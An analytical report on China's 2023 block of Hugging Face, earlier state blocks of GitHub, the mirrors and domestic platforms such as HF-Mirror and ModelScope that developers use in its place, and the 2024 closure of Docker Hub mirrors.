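When web traffic is unencrypted, a censor can see which page a user is requesting. China's filters can cut off a request for a single article if its address contains a banned word, while leaving the rest of the site accessible. Encryption hides everything after the site's name. A government that objects to one model on Hugging Face can see that a user is connecting to huggingface.co, but not which of the site's millions of models the user wants. It therefore has to block all of them or none.

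A state can block material on a separate domain without blocking the main site. Hugging Face keeps interactive demonstrations on hf.space, and GitHub serves individual files from raw.githubusercontent.com. In 2023 some Indian providers blocked GitHub's file domain but not its main site, citing a court order. Some Chinese providers also restrict the file domain.

States have tried other ways to target a single page. One is to ask the host to geo-block it, which GitHub did for Russia in 2014. Another is to impersonate the site. In January 2013 and again in March 2020, someone intercepted Chinese users' connections to GitHub and presented a false security certificate, which would have let the interceptor read the traffic. Browsers detected the false certificate and warned users.

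In March 2015 attackers tried to force GitHub to remove material instead. They inserted a script into web traffic bound for the Chinese company Baidu. The script made the browsers of people outside China repeatedly request GitHub pages that offered tools for evading censorship. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and other researchers traced the attack to a system located alongside China's firewall. GitHub said the aim seemed to be to make it remove a particular kind of content.

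Encrypting the site's name as well would remove the last information a censor can use to identify the site. When connections used encrypted SNI, an early technique for this, China could only block all of them or allow all of them. It blocked them all in mid-2020. Few sites depended on the technique at the time, so the block disrupted little ordinary traffic.

### China's block of Hugging Face

Before the block, Hugging Face was trying to expand in China. It opened an account on the messaging platform WeChat in November 2022, started a Chinese-language blog in April 2023 and appointed a head of its China business, who spoke at a government-sponsored AI conference in Shanghai that July.

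The best evidence for when the block began comes from GFWeb, a system that tests which sites China's firewall filters (Hoang, Dalek and colleagues, 2024). The researchers rent servers inside China and run others abroad. They send messages containing a site's name between them and record whether the firewall cuts the connection. Because they control both ends, they don't put volunteers at risk. Between February 2022 and September 2023, they tested 1.02 billion domain names. The firewall's filter for unencrypted traffic blocked about 943,000 sites, and its filter for encrypted traffic blocked about 55,000.

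Chiu (2024), who had early access to GFWeb for the news site Rest of World, reported that its data date the block of huggingface.co to 7 May 2023. China had blocked ChatGPT's domain on 2 March. Consistent with the May date, a user of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu complained on 8 May about being unable to open Hugging Face. But L-Squared, an anonymous writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, reported in *Hugging Face Blocked! "Self-Castrating" China's ML Development* that service resumed soon afterwards and that the lasting outage began by 12 September. The block most likely started in May and was intermittent at first.

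A senior engineer in Beijing who wrote on Zhihu as Johnson7788 spent almost four weeks trying to have the site restored. He ran network tests, concluded that the Chinese authorities were responsible, and called and emailed government offices, each of which passed him on to someone else. On 30 September he wrote to the national centre for cybersecurity emergencies that model training had become almost impossible. His Zhihu post about the effort received about 1,000 upvotes before it disappeared in mid-October.

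On 20 October 2023, Hugging Face acknowledged "regrettable accessibility issues in China". A spokesperson told Matsakis that "there's not much we can do against government regulations for now" (*Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms 'regrettable accessibility issues' in China*, 2023). The company didn't say which regulations it meant.

The Chinese government has not explained the block. L-Squared and Matsakis both suggest it was related to China's rules on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The rules require public services to follow existing limits on online speech, and many models on Hugging Face do not follow those limits. The rules could explain why the block became permanent in September, but they were not yet in force when the block began in May.

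Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Chiu that the government is sensitive about tools for generating content that it does not control. Ding thought developers might still use VPNs, while ordinary people would find it harder to make, for example, a video mocking party leaders. L-Squared adds that officials may have wanted to push developers towards Chinese platforms. Officials could have had both motives, and no public evidence shows which mattered more.

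In *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms*, Berger and Shavitt tested how thorough the block was. Over about two months in spring 2024, they asked more than 850,000 DNS servers around the world, including 124,728 in China, for the addresses of 61 AI-related domains. They checked whether the answers led to the right network. For huggingface.co, 98% of the answers from mainland China were wrong, 1% were correct and 1% were errors. Hong Kong and Macao did not block any of the domains.

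The 98% is a share of DNS answers, not of people who lost access. Almost all the requests came from computers outside China, and none came from inside it. China's middleboxes forge replies to requests that cross the border in either direction, so some of the false answers may have come from them rather than from the servers the researchers were testing. Still, when a Chinese DNS server looks up huggingface.co abroad, its request passes through the same middleboxes, so users with default DNS settings would usually have got a false answer too.

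The study also found that China seemed to block only 14 of the 61 domains. These included ChatGPT's chat page, the image-model site Civitai and Meta's page for its Llama models, but not OpenAI's main site or the image generator Midjourney. A site may still fail to open when its DNS answer is correct, because the state may use another filter. For instance, the study found no DNS blocking of Google's chatbot Bard, even though China had blocked Google's services for years. Two years later, the censorship monitor Voidly (2026) made only about a dozen attempts to reach Bard's successor, Gemini, from China, but all of them failed.

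### Who lost access, and what remains blocked

The effect of the block depends on who is connecting. Researchers at companies and universities tend to have legal access to a VPN, so L-Squared expected most of them to keep using Hugging Face. Individual programmers and beginners often lack a stable VPN. Those who have one may be afraid to use it, because the authorities had recently taken three years' salary from a Chinese programmer who used a VPN. This fits Roberts's theory that friction mainly stops people with little time, money or skill.

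Restrictions could affect some companies even if their engineers can reach the site. Draft security rules in 2023 would have barred consumer AI services from training on information that China blocks, which would include datasets on Hugging Face. The rules would also have barred these services from building on models that were not registered with the Chinese authorities, and almost no models on Hugging Face were registered.

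China's block on Hugging Face has not stopped Chinese companies from publishing their models there. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face CEO* that Chinese models still had a large share of the site's downloads in August 2026. Those downloads come from all over the world, so they don't measure how many people in China use the site.

The restrictions may have widened since. For a long time people in China could open hf.space even though the main site was blocked. In *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, a short thread on Hugging Face's forum from March 2026 or earlier, users report that it had stopped working on many networks. The reports are credible, but one user replied that nobody had formally measured this, so they do not establish how widespread the problem is. If they are right, users could no longer try a model in a browser without downloading it.

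Hugging Face's main site still appears to be blocked in China. *【HuggingFace】model下载超级慢* ("Hugging Face model downloads super slow"; 安全风信子, 2026), a guide published on a Tencent site for developers in February 2026, describes slow downloads and connection errors as a frequent problem there. More recent measurements are scarce. On 30 November 2026, Voidly's *Is Hugging Face blocked in China?* listed no verdict because the monitor had paused its checks to review their source. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), which relies on volunteers to test sites around the world, can't easily supply the missing measurements because China has blocked it since July 2023.

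### Blocks of GitHub

GitHub hosts far more than AI, so blocking it affects almost everyone who writes software. At least four countries have still blocked it, and the table lists the best-documented cases.

| Country | Start of block | Material at issue | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 21 January 2013 | Reportedly political posts | Access returned on 23 January after protests |
| India | Order of 17 December 2014 | Extremist posts on text-sharing sites | The ministry announced on 2 January 2015 that it would unblock GitHub's text-sharing service, but some users still had trouble on 4 January |
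| Russia | 2 December 2014 | Copies of a suicide manual | Access returned after GitHub withheld the manual from visitors in Russia |
| Turkey | 9 October 2016 | A minister's leaked emails | Access returned after 18 hours |

The blocks in India and Russia show how imprecise this method is. India's order covered 32 web addresses, including GitHub and the Internet Archive, because officials said that supporters of the Islamic State used such sites to post propaganda. The order specified what to block but not how, so customers of Vodafone and Hathway lost access to GitHub while customers of Airtel could still use it. In Russia, the regulator objected to a text that someone had added to an unrelated software project and others had copied. Because GitHub encrypts its traffic, providers had to block the whole site.

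Even Turkey's short block of GitHub caused errors in programs that automatically fetch components from it, such as the software installer Homebrew. A block of Hugging Face disrupts AI software in the same way.

China has not imposed a lasting full block on GitHub since 2013, but access is unreliable. In October 2023, while Hugging Face was blocked, GitHub was unavailable without a VPN for part of a week, and access returned by 18 October. As of 2024, many developers in China used VPNs or mirrors because connections were slow or dropped.

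### Russia and GitHub in May 2026

Whether Russia interfered with GitHub in May 2026 is less certain. Meduza's *GitHub access deteriorates in Russia as internet regulator denies blocking* cites OONI figures showing that, on average, no more than 4% of connections had shown problems in the weeks before 5 May. On 5 May, 10% failed, and on 6 and 7 May, 16% did. Roskomnadzor denied that it was blocking the site. On 20 May, it said its specialists had inspected GitHub and found "no problem with access and functionality", according to Interfax's *Russia not blocking GitHub, specialists record no problems with access* (2026).

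The two accounts do not necessarily conflict, since an inspection on or shortly before 20 May is weak evidence of what was happening on 6 May. The increase could have come from a technical fault, a change in which volunteers ran tests, or a trial block on a few networks. If ordinary failures stayed at 4%, a complete block affecting one connection in eight would produce the observed 16%, as would a fault that made the same proportion of connections fail at random across the country.

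These possibilities would affect users very differently. If 16% of connections fail at random, trying again usually works, and only about 0.4% of users would fail three times in a row. Trying again doesn't help customers whose provider blocks the site. Random failures can still disrupt automated work. A program that has to fetch ten files without retrying would fail 83% of the time if 16% of connections fail, and 34% of the time if 4% do.

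Whatever the cause, a 16% failure rate is far from a full block, and most people in Russia could evidently still reach GitHub in early May 2026. In April, Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia's Telegram crackdown hits record high, with 95% of requests failing* (2026) reported failure rates of 95% for Telegram and 89% for both WhatsApp and Signal, also from OONI's data.

The regulator's denial is weak evidence, however, because Russian authorities had blamed earlier disruptions of Telegram on technical problems before they acknowledged restricting it, according to Na Svyazi. Official records can also differ from what users experience. Russia's registry of blocked sites recorded an order to unblock the social network Bluesky on 13 April 2026, but OONI's tests continued to find it blocked on several networks (Xynou, *Russia blocked Bluesky*). The GitHub figures justify suspicion but don't establish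 that the state deliberately restricted the site.

### Research platforms

AI developers also depend on sites for finding papers, sharing data and running code. China has blocked Google's services almost completely since 2014. The block affects Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and Colab, which lets people run code on Google's computers from a web browser, because both use addresses under google.com. Colab provides free computing power as well as software, so a student with a weak laptop can't replace it by copying a file from a friend, as they might with a model.

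Kaggle, a site for datasets and machine-learning competitions, also belongs to Google but has its own domain, so blocking google.com does not automatically block it. Berger and Shavitt didn't test it, and its status in China is less well documented than that of Google's main services. There also appears to be no documented national block of arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post their papers. A developer in China who can't download a model from Hugging Face may therefore still be able to read how its makers built it.

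### Whether economic cost makes states back down

A common argument is that governments won't block sites their own programmers need, or will soon give in if they try. Matsakis, for example, suggests that GitHub remains accessible in China most of the time because many developers could not do their jobs without it.

China's reversal in January 2013 fits this well. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, wrote on Sina Weibo that the block would cut the country's programmers off from the world and make them less competitive. Users shared the post more than 80,000 times, and access returned two days after the block started. The timing is some evidence that the criticism led to the reversal, but not proof, because the government didn't explain its decision.

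The other reversals are weaker evidence. Russia restored GitHub after the company withheld the text that the regulator had objected to, so the state got what it wanted. India also made access depend on sites' cooperation. Turkey blocked GitHub to stop people from reading leaked emails, and it had less reason to keep the block once the emails had spread elsewhere. In these cases the economic cost may have encouraged a quick settlement, but it did not force the state to give up its demand.

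The argument does not fit Hugging Face well. Developers in China protested that block too, in 2023, and warned that the country would fall behind in AI. The block remained, even though AI was a national priority and the site has since grown several times larger.

One reason may be that the block affected the most influential people least. Large companies and universities could use VPNs legally, so it mainly affected individuals and beginners. The protest was also much smaller than in 2013, and the most popular account of the problem disappeared from Zhihu. Hugging Face could not satisfy the government by removing a single page, because much of what it offers may conflict with Chinese rules.

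Timing probably mattered too. By 2013, Chinese programmers already used GitHub in their everyday work. China blocked Hugging Face earlier in that site's growth, much as it blocked encrypted SNI before many sites relied on it. Once users had arranged VPNs, mirrors or other sources, keeping the block in place harmed the country less than a sudden new block would have.

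## Whether mirrors can replace a blocked repository

People in China who can't open Hugging Face can download many of its public models from HF-Mirror, though not always reliably. HF-Mirror is a free Chinese-language site that its operator calls a public-service project. It doesn't replace Hugging Face's accounts, uploads and approvals, and it will stay online only as long as the Chinese authorities don't shut it down.

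### How one setting redirects a download

Hugging Face's download software contacts the address in a setting called HF_ENDPOINT. The company's documentation suggests changing this setting if an organisation runs a private hub. Lightrun's *Is it possible to make HF_ENDPOINT endpoint overridable in environment variable* records a request for this option in one of Hugging Face's software libraries, in which the requester wrote that it was also "necessary for China".

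To download GPT-2 through the mirror hf-mirror.com, a user sets the HF_ENDPOINT environment variable to that address and runs the usual command. China's filters match the name huggingface.co, so they don't block the request. The mirror then either supplies a stored copy or, if its own servers can reach Hugging Face, forwards the request there.

Large files make mirrors expensive to run. A mirror can avoid most of the cost by redirecting users to Hugging Face's delivery network, but only if they can reach that network from China. Otherwise it has to send the data itself. Sufy CDN's *Huggingface 镜像站* ("Hugging Face mirror site"), a second public mirror that uses the same setting, gives a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters as its example. At 2 bytes per parameter, the file is 28 gigabytes. If 1,000 people a day downloaded it, the mirror would have to send an average of 2.6 gigabits per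 second. The example also shows that people in China may download even a Chinese company's model through an American site.

HF-Mirror doesn't disclose on its home page how much it stores and how much it only relays, so it is unclear how many models would remain available if Hugging Face shut down or cut the mirror off.

Models that need approval are harder to get through a mirror. Meta, for instance, shares Llama 2 only with users who have applied for it. HF-Mirror has no login, which its operator says protects users' accounts. A user therefore has to log in to Hugging Face, apply for the model, create an access token and include it in the command that downloads the model from the mirror. Someone in China needs a VPN or help from abroad at least once to do this. The token also passes through the mirror, so the user has to trust the operator not to keep it. Downloading a re-uploaded copy of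 the model would avoid the login, but the user would then have to trust whoever posted it.

### Mirrors in ordinary software

Many users don't have to find a mirror themselves, because the makers of their software have already found one. Xinference, a program for running AI models, normally downloads them from Hugging Face. Xinference's *Download Sources* recommends HF-Mirror to users who have trouble connecting. If the computer's language is Simplified Chinese, the program automatically downloads from ModelScope instead.

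A computer's language setting is only a rough guide to its location. A Chinese speaker in Singapore may be sent to ModelScope even though Hugging Face isn't blocked there, while someone in Shanghai whose computer is set to English will keep trying the blocked site. Xinference's *Environments Variables* describes a setting that lets either user change the source manually.

MindNLP uses HF-Mirror by default and offers four other sources, including ModelScope and a service run by Gitee. No single source has every model, according to MindNLP. The sources also label versions differently, so a program written for one may fail with another until the user changes the version label in the code.

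These defaults weaken the friction argument. Roberts found that many people who knew about China's firewall didn't know how to get around it, but a user of MindNLP doesn't need to know that a block exists. However, many programs now depend on one mirror, so they all fail when it does. Switching between mirrors automatically partly solves this, and the guide by 安全风信子 on Tencent's developer site explains how.

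### What mirrors do badly

The makers of pyVideoTrans, a video translation program, also chose HF-Mirror as the default, but they now complain in their documentation that it has become "increasingly unstable", with failed downloads, timeouts and a limit on how many requests a user may send. They now recommend trying the official site through a VPN first. Users without a VPN can try a special download tool or get packaged copies of the models from GitHub.

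Hugging Face also limits requests. In *Getting 429 Too Many Request*, a thread on the company's forum, a user whose group of computers kept loading the same model hit the limit and found that paying for a better account didn't help. The limit seemed to depend on the internet address. If so, a relay would be likely to hit it, because it sends thousands of people's requests from a few addresses.

Mirrors without logins don't let users publish, so a Chinese developer who wants to upload a model to Hugging Face or answer questions about it still needs the original site. Some downloads also fail because certain datasets come with scripts that contain Hugging Face's address, and users have to edit these scripts by hand. Mirrors also have to keep up with technical changes. For example, Apache OpenDAL, a library for reading stored files, uses Hugging Face's newer Xet transfer system by default, according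 to its documentation, with ordinary web downloads as the alternative.

HF-Mirror asks for donations and carries advertising for a Chinese cloud computing company. University mirrors distribute free software rather than AI models, but they show what can go wrong when a service has limited resources. At Huazhong University of Science and Technology (HUST), two disks failed and corrupted some files. According to Liu's *Mirror Site Disk Recovery*, the maintainers had no proper monitoring, so they found out around September 2026 from failed updates and users' complaints. In August they had stopped copying a collection of Android apps that took up more than 6 terabytes but had accounted for less than 200 gigabytes of traffic in six months.

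On those terms nobody would store all of Hugging Face, but storing only the popular models is more feasible. Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 models account for half of all downloads. If those models averaged 20 gigabytes each, which is a guess, they would take up about 58 terabytes. The HUST mirror had about 110 terabytes free after its repairs.

Stored copies would also protect users against changes at Hugging Face. *英伟达129亿美元买下Hugging Face* ("Nvidia buys Hugging Face for $12.9 billion"), an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, discusses an August 2026 report that Nvidia had agreed to buy the company. The Chinese firm behind Gitee took the news as a warning against relying on a single foreign platform. Users of a mirror that only relays requests still rely on Hugging Face, even if they never visit the original site.

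### What a matching hash proves

Users also have to trust that a mirror sends them genuine files. A hash check does little by itself, because once HF_ENDPOINT points to a mirror, the hash also comes from the mirror, and a dishonest operator could change both the file and its hash.

Users can check a mirrored model against its hash if they get the hash from somewhere other than the mirror. The hash is only 64 characters long, so even if the model is 140 gigabytes, a friend abroad can copy the hash from Hugging Face's website into a text message. A second mirror is a weaker source for the hash, but it helps if the two mirrors have independent operators.

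A file that matches a genuine hash is identical to the original, but the original may itself be unsafe. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (2023) found that Hugging Face's defences were incomplete or not widely used, which left room for malicious models. The file may also be out of date, because a mirror can supply an old version with that version's correct hash. The check covers only the files that the user tests, so someone who verifies the weights but not the small program files supplied with them could still run altered code.

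Nor does a mismatch prove tampering. The developer may have updated the model, or the mirror may have a faulty disk, as at HUST.

### The closure of Docker Hub mirrors in June 2024

The best evidence on whether China can close mirrors comes from Docker Hub, an American site for container images. A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run, and many companies install AI software this way. Docker Hub's web pages became unreachable in China in mid-May 2023, the month the block of Hugging Face began, according to *Does Docker Hub Work in China?*, a guide by AppInChina, a firm that helps foreign software companies enter China. For about a year afterwards, developers could still get images through mirrors at universities and cloud companies.

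Full-Stack DevOps & Kubernetes' *How to Bypass Dockerhub Mirror Outages with Alternative Registries* reports that several universities announced they would stop mirroring Docker Hub on 6 June 2024. The table shows what happened to particular services.

| Operator | What happened | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Ended its Docker Hub mirror | A notice from superiors, under a "regulatory requirement" |
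| University of Science and Technology of China | Its Docker Hub mirror stopped working | None documented |
| Nanjing University, Tencent, NetEase | Their addresses failed in a test | None documented |
| Alibaba Cloud | From 2 July, limited its service to its own cloud customers and to certain images | To "further standardize" use |
| QVQNetwork | Closed all its software mirrors on 1 November | Concerns about regulation and compliance |

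The clearest statement about who gave the instruction is SJTUG's *由监管要求下架 dockerhub 镜像* ("Docker Hub mirror removed by regulatory requirement"), a notice from the group that runs Shanghai Jiao Tong's mirror. It attributes the decision to unnamed superiors, who could be the university's own managers passing on a government order. AppInChina also writes that mirrors "were required to shut down" without naming an authority. There is good evidence that at least one university acted on an official instruction, but these sources don't show which agency issued it or how many operators received it. A failed test at Tencent or NetEase doesn't show why the service failed. Alibaba Cloud's *Announcement on the adjustment of the image accelerator feature of Container Registry* (2024) and QVQNetwork's *Notice of Planned Closure of mirrors.qvq.net.cn* (2024) suggest regulatory pressure but don't mention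 a specific order.

Docker itself is an unlikely cause. It had cut off users in Russia a week earlier, but a commenter wrote in August 2024 that, as far as they knew, the company did not deny access from China. A participant quotes the comment in *Can't open website*, a thread on Docker's forum.

The closures were selective, and the state evidently doesn't object to mirrors as such. Arch Linux's *Mirror Details* shows that Shanghai Jiao Tong's mirror of the Linux system Arch was still complete in March 2026. Tsinghua University distributes the Docker program itself, although TUNA's *Docker CE 软件仓库* ("Docker CE software repository") warns that this "is not dockerhub". In August 2026, more than 27 universities and research institutes formally launched a joint mirror service with support from China's education network.

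One possible reason for the difference is that anyone can upload to Docker Hub, whereas a Linux system's maintainers choose its official packages. According to SJTUG's *docker-registry*, Shanghai Jiao Tong's mirror was a reverse proxy that passed requests on to Docker Hub instead of offering a chosen selection. If unvetted uploads were the problem, HF-Mirror faces the same risk, because anyone can upload to Hugging Face too.

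Developers adapted quickly. Six days after the closures, *Nexus3搭建Docker Hub镜像服务* (2024) ("Building a Docker Hub mirror service with Nexus3") explained how to run a private mirror on a server with 4 gigabytes of memory. Users in the forum thread *Docker Hub 无法访问* ("Docker Hub is unreachable") set up their own relays through the American company Cloudflare, though some couldn't get them to work. On 30 August, *DockerHub镜像无法下载的解决方案* (2024) ("Solutions for DockerHub images that won't download") listed six small public mirrors that still worked. By October, *docker pull 超时Timeout失败的解决办法* (2024) ("How to fix docker pull timeouts") was recommending AtomHub, a domestic collection of images led by a Chinese open-source foundation.

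Images therefore remained available to people who knew where to find them. But instead of mirrors run by famous universities, users had to rely on little-known addresses, whose operators they had less reason to trust, or set up their own server. None of these guides shows how many people followed the advice or gave up. Some university access returned two years later, when the HUST mirror began offering selected container images on 14 October 2026.

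### Company caches and peer-to-peer sharing

An order to a few universities doesn't affect copies held by companies. Pulp's *hf cli integration* explains how an organisation can store models on its own server with Pulp, a program for managing software collections. Employees set HF_ENDPOINT to the server's internal address. Once the server holds a model, they can load it even if Hugging Face is unavailable.

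Peer-to-peer software spreads a file by having each computer that receives a piece pass it on to others. Dragonfly, a program first built to distribute container images at Alibaba, can now fetch models directly from Hugging Face and ModelScope. If 200 machines each downloaded a 130-gigabyte model, they would pull 26 terabytes from the hub. With Dragonfly, one machine downloads the file and the rest share the pieces, so the organisation fetches only about 130 gigabytes from outside, according to Madduri's *P2P-Accelerated AI Model Downloads*. Staff can also load the first copy onto a network that has no internet connection.

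A block has little effect on an organisation that keeps models on its own server, provided that one employee can get each new model by some other route. This doesn't help students, who have no company server and can't use one as outsiders.

Public peer-to-peer networks might fill that gap. *Libraries, Integrations and Hubs for Decentralized AI using IPFS* (2022) describes tools for sharing models over IPFS, a network that identifies files by their hashes instead of their location. Any member can supply a file, so a state cannot cut off access by closing a single mirror, and the recipient can check the file against its hash. But users have to get the right hash from someone they trust, and enough members have to keep the file online. Neither MindNLP nor pyVideoTrans lists IPFS as an alternative. As long as HF-Mirror works, most users have little reason to learn a new system.

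### Tolerance or failed enforcement

HF-Mirror may survive because officials want to close such mirrors but can't, or because they leave them open for companies and universities that need foreign models. The second explanation would fit Roberts's account of a barrier that is leaky by design.

It is hard to believe that the Chinese authorities are unable to block HF-Mirror. The site has a well-known address, a donation button, a WeChat group and a commercial partner in China. The authorities could add it to the filters that already block Hugging Face, or put pressure on the partner. They also act against websites in large numbers. A recent campaign against AI misuse dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), although it targeted false information, impersonation and harmful content rather than model downloads.

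China's experience with a different kind of relay suggests that closing every mirror would be much harder. These relays resell access to closed models such as Claude, whose makers don't serve users in China. Jiang (2026) reported in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* that the Ministry of State Security warned developers about them in June 2026, citing data leaks. Two weeks later, *AI中转站，面临整治“风暴”* (2026) ("AI relay stations face a 'storm' of rectification"), from the state news agency 中新网, described a crackdown. Police had already detained some operators. 钛媒体's *AI中转站的生死一梦* ("The life-and-death dream of AI relay stations") describes a young man who built a relay in a weekend in late 2025. By its third month it took in more than 50,000 yuan (about $7,000) a month, and in May 2026 police took him away in Shanghai.

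Yet many relays were still running in September. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives a much lower figure in its summary, more than 10,800. Even that is more than police could easily shut down one by one. But relay operators earn money, which gives them a reason to take risks. If a free mirror funded by donations and advertising were shut down, fewer replacements would probably appear, though the small Docker Hub mirrors of 2024 show that there would be some.

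The state could probably close HF-Mirror but not all of its successors. The mirror's survival doesn't prove that the state deliberately tolerates it. Perhaps no agency considers the mirror its responsibility, or officials don't think it matters enough to act. Docker Hub's mirrors also ran for about a year after the Docker Hub website became unreachable, which could have been due to a policy, an oversight or a slow decision.

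If hf-mirror.com stopped working on many Chinese networks and its operator kept returning at new addresses, enforcement would be failing. Regular tests from inside China could detect this, as GFWeb did for Hugging Face. Years of uninterrupted service at one address would instead suggest that the authorities tolerate the mirror or have neglected it.

To tell those two apart, researchers would need signs that officials had made a choice, such as an official registration that described the site's purpose or a state university's instructions to use it. Researchers could also compare the mirror's catalogue with Hugging Face's. If only politically sensitive models were missing, the operator would probably be following conditions that an official had set or that the operator had guessed. If officials shut the mirror once Chinese platforms had the models that companies need, they had probably been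 tolerating it as a stopgap.

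## Whether domestic platforms become substitutes

Chinese platforms already have many of the models that companies need. Nearly every large Chinese developer publishes on Alibaba's ModelScope, so a firm that wants a leading Chinese model can usually do without Hugging Face. ModelScope is a weaker replacement for someone who needs an obscure foreign adaptation of a model, or who wants foreigners to notice their work.

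### What a substitute has to supply

Model files are the easiest part of a foreign repository for a domestic platform to replace, because it can copy them. Downloads on Hugging Face are concentrated on a tiny share of its models, so a small, well-chosen catalogue could meet much of the demand.

The remaining demand is spread across a huge number of models that each have few users. Someone might need a version of Llama trained on Cantonese medical notes, for example. No operator can predict all these needs, so the platform has to attract the people who make such models and give them a reason to keep uploading.

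Users also visit a repository to report faults, ask questions and decide whom to trust. Followers and old discussions help with this, but a domestic platform doesn't get them by copying model files. It also has to work with the software people already use. If developers have to convert every model or rewrite their programs, many will prefer a mirror of the foreign site.

### How the Chinese platforms grew

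Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting platform, is older than the country's model repositories. The Shenzhen company Open Source China started it in 2013, according to Feng's *Gitee, China's answer to GitHub, to review all code*. In 2020 Gitee won a government contract for an independent Chinese repository of open-source software. At the time, American sanctions were cutting off Chinese companies such as Huawei from American technology, and the journalist Borak described Gitee as the country's "plan B". By May 2022 Gitee had 8 million users and more than 20 million projects, about a tenth of GitHub's totals.

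Few of those projects were AI models. In October 2023, L-Squared found about 200 results for "Llama" on Gitee, compared with more than 9,000 on Hugging Face.

Alibaba launched ModelScope with a committee of the China Computer Federation, a professional society, in November 2022, half a year before China began to block Hugging Face. The table shows ModelScope's growth. The later figures come from the Shanghai government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025), the Hangzhou government's *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (2026), ModelScope's own report, *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), and an article on a state news site, *China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem Fuels Global Innovation* (Liao, 2026).

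| Date | Models on ModelScope | Users | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Not given | 1 million | Shanghai government |
| July 2023 | Over 1,000 | 2 million | L-Squared |
| July 2024 | 5,749 | Not given | Zhao and colleagues |
| Mid-2025 | Over 70,000 | 16 million | Shanghai government |
| January 2026 | Over 140,000 | Over 20 million | Hangzhou government |
| April 2026 | Over 170,000 | Over 25 million | Dai and colleagues |
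| November 2026 | Over 120,000 | Over 33 million | Liao |

The last two model counts conflict. ModelScope may have deleted duplicates over the summer, or the November figure may be out of date or use a narrower definition. Either way, the gap with Hugging Face has narrowed, from 131 Hugging Face models for each one on ModelScope in July 2024 to between 18 and 25 now.

In July 2024, OpenCSG, a start-up's platform, hosted more models than ModelScope. Zhao and colleagues counted 26,187 on OpenCSG, but only 624 on WiseModel and 272 on the hub for Baidu's PaddlePaddle software.

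China Electronics News reported in December 2023 that the OpenAtom Foundation, China's first open-source foundation, had used state funds to build a code host called AtomGit with Alibaba and the programmers' site CSDN. CSDN had launched another code host, GitCode, with Huawei's cloud division in September 2023. AtomGit and GitCode began to merge in October 2025.

At that point AtomGit had more than 1.6 million developers, according to Pandaily's *New AI Community Launches with Full Support for Domestic GPUs and NPUs* (2025). The foundation's director wanted ten times as many developers and forty times as many models within three years. In August 2026, Chen and He (2026) cited an industry ministry official who said that the "national" AI open-source community had more than 11 million users and 70,000 models. The platform was not named, but AtomGit fits the description. If it is AtomGit, many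 of the new users may already have had GitCode accounts.

### Files and the long tail

In 2023, L-Squared doubted that any Chinese hub could match Hugging Face, because companies seemed reluctant to upload models to a competitor's site. Dai and colleagues now list Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot among the contributors to Alibaba's ModelScope, so at least some competitors, including Baidu, do upload there. The list doesn't show how much each company uploads or how promptly.

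However, a platform with only Chinese models would not be an adequate substitute for Hugging Face. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese developers also use American open models extensively. Someone has to upload those models and their updates to ModelScope, so a block on Hugging Face leaves ModelScope dependent on people who can get past the block.

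The long tail of models is still much thinner on ModelScope than on Hugging Face. ModelScope has roughly 200 to 280 users per model, while Hugging Face reported 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, or about six users per model. The two companies may count users differently, and Alibaba has a commercial interest in reporting a large number. But even if ModelScope had only a tenth of the users it reports, they would have published at most a third as many models per person as Hugging Face users. These ratios overstate the shortage of useful models, because many models on Hugging Face get hardly any downloads.

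The figures for adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models are more favourable. China's trade promotion council, CCPIT, published a total of more than 300,000, of which 151,448 were on Hugging Face. That would leave about half elsewhere, most obviously on ModelScope. But that half, about 149,000 models, is larger than ModelScope's entire catalogue in the November count, so some must be on other platforms, or the total must include models that were counted twice or no longer exist.

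According to Liao, individuals developed about 95% of the nearly 23,000 applications on ModelScope. Many people evidently build applications there, even if they publish few new models.

### Reputation and tools

ModelScope gives developers several reasons to build a reputation on the site. In November 2025 it opened a centre in Hangzhou with desks, laboratories and help for start-ups, and more than 60 developers moved in within weeks. CCPIT Nanjing's *Nanjing Hosts AI Talent Summit 2026 and ModelScope Developer Conference* (2026) reports that Nanjing announced AI policies and closer cooperation with Alibaba at a ModelScope event.

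Dai and colleagues also surveyed more than 10,000 people and report that 96% were ready to share work they had built on other people's models. Only 46% were "very willing", and the rest wanted conditions or incentives. About 53% named job opportunities as an effect of open-source communities or AI on their careers. People who answer a platform's own survey are probably keener than most, but these answers suggest that a domestic reputation is valuable.

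Domestic platforms have less value abroad. Long, Liu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Suggestions on building China's artificial intelligence open source innovation ecosystem* that Chinese platforms had little international influence and that developers still depended heavily on GitHub and Hugging Face. They cited GitHub's count of 9.96 million developers in China in the third quarter of 2024. Gitee was then eleven years old and had millions of users, but it had not replaced GitHub.

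Tool compatibility is a smaller problem than in 2023, when contributors to Baidu's platform had to use PaddlePaddle rather than the more common PyTorch. ModelScope (2026) maintains a Python library for running, training and evaluating models, and programs such as Xinference can switch to the site automatically. GitCode offers models, datasets, online demonstrations and notebooks for running code, much like Hugging Face and Google's Colab.

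ModelScope also says it has given away more than 100 million hours of GPU time. That averages about four hours for each of its 25 million users, but most probably never ask for any. A student with a weak laptop may care more about free GPU time than about the size of the catalogue. Long and colleagues point out that most Chinese AI frameworks still build on foreign software such as PyTorch. If developers lost access to PyTorch's updates, a domestic repository would not help much.

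### What domestic control costs developers

In May 2022 Gitee hid its existing public projects until its staff had reviewed them, and began reviewing every new project by hand before making it public. Gitee said it was "forced out of necessity" and promised more staff and better technology to speed up reviews, but gave no reason for the change.

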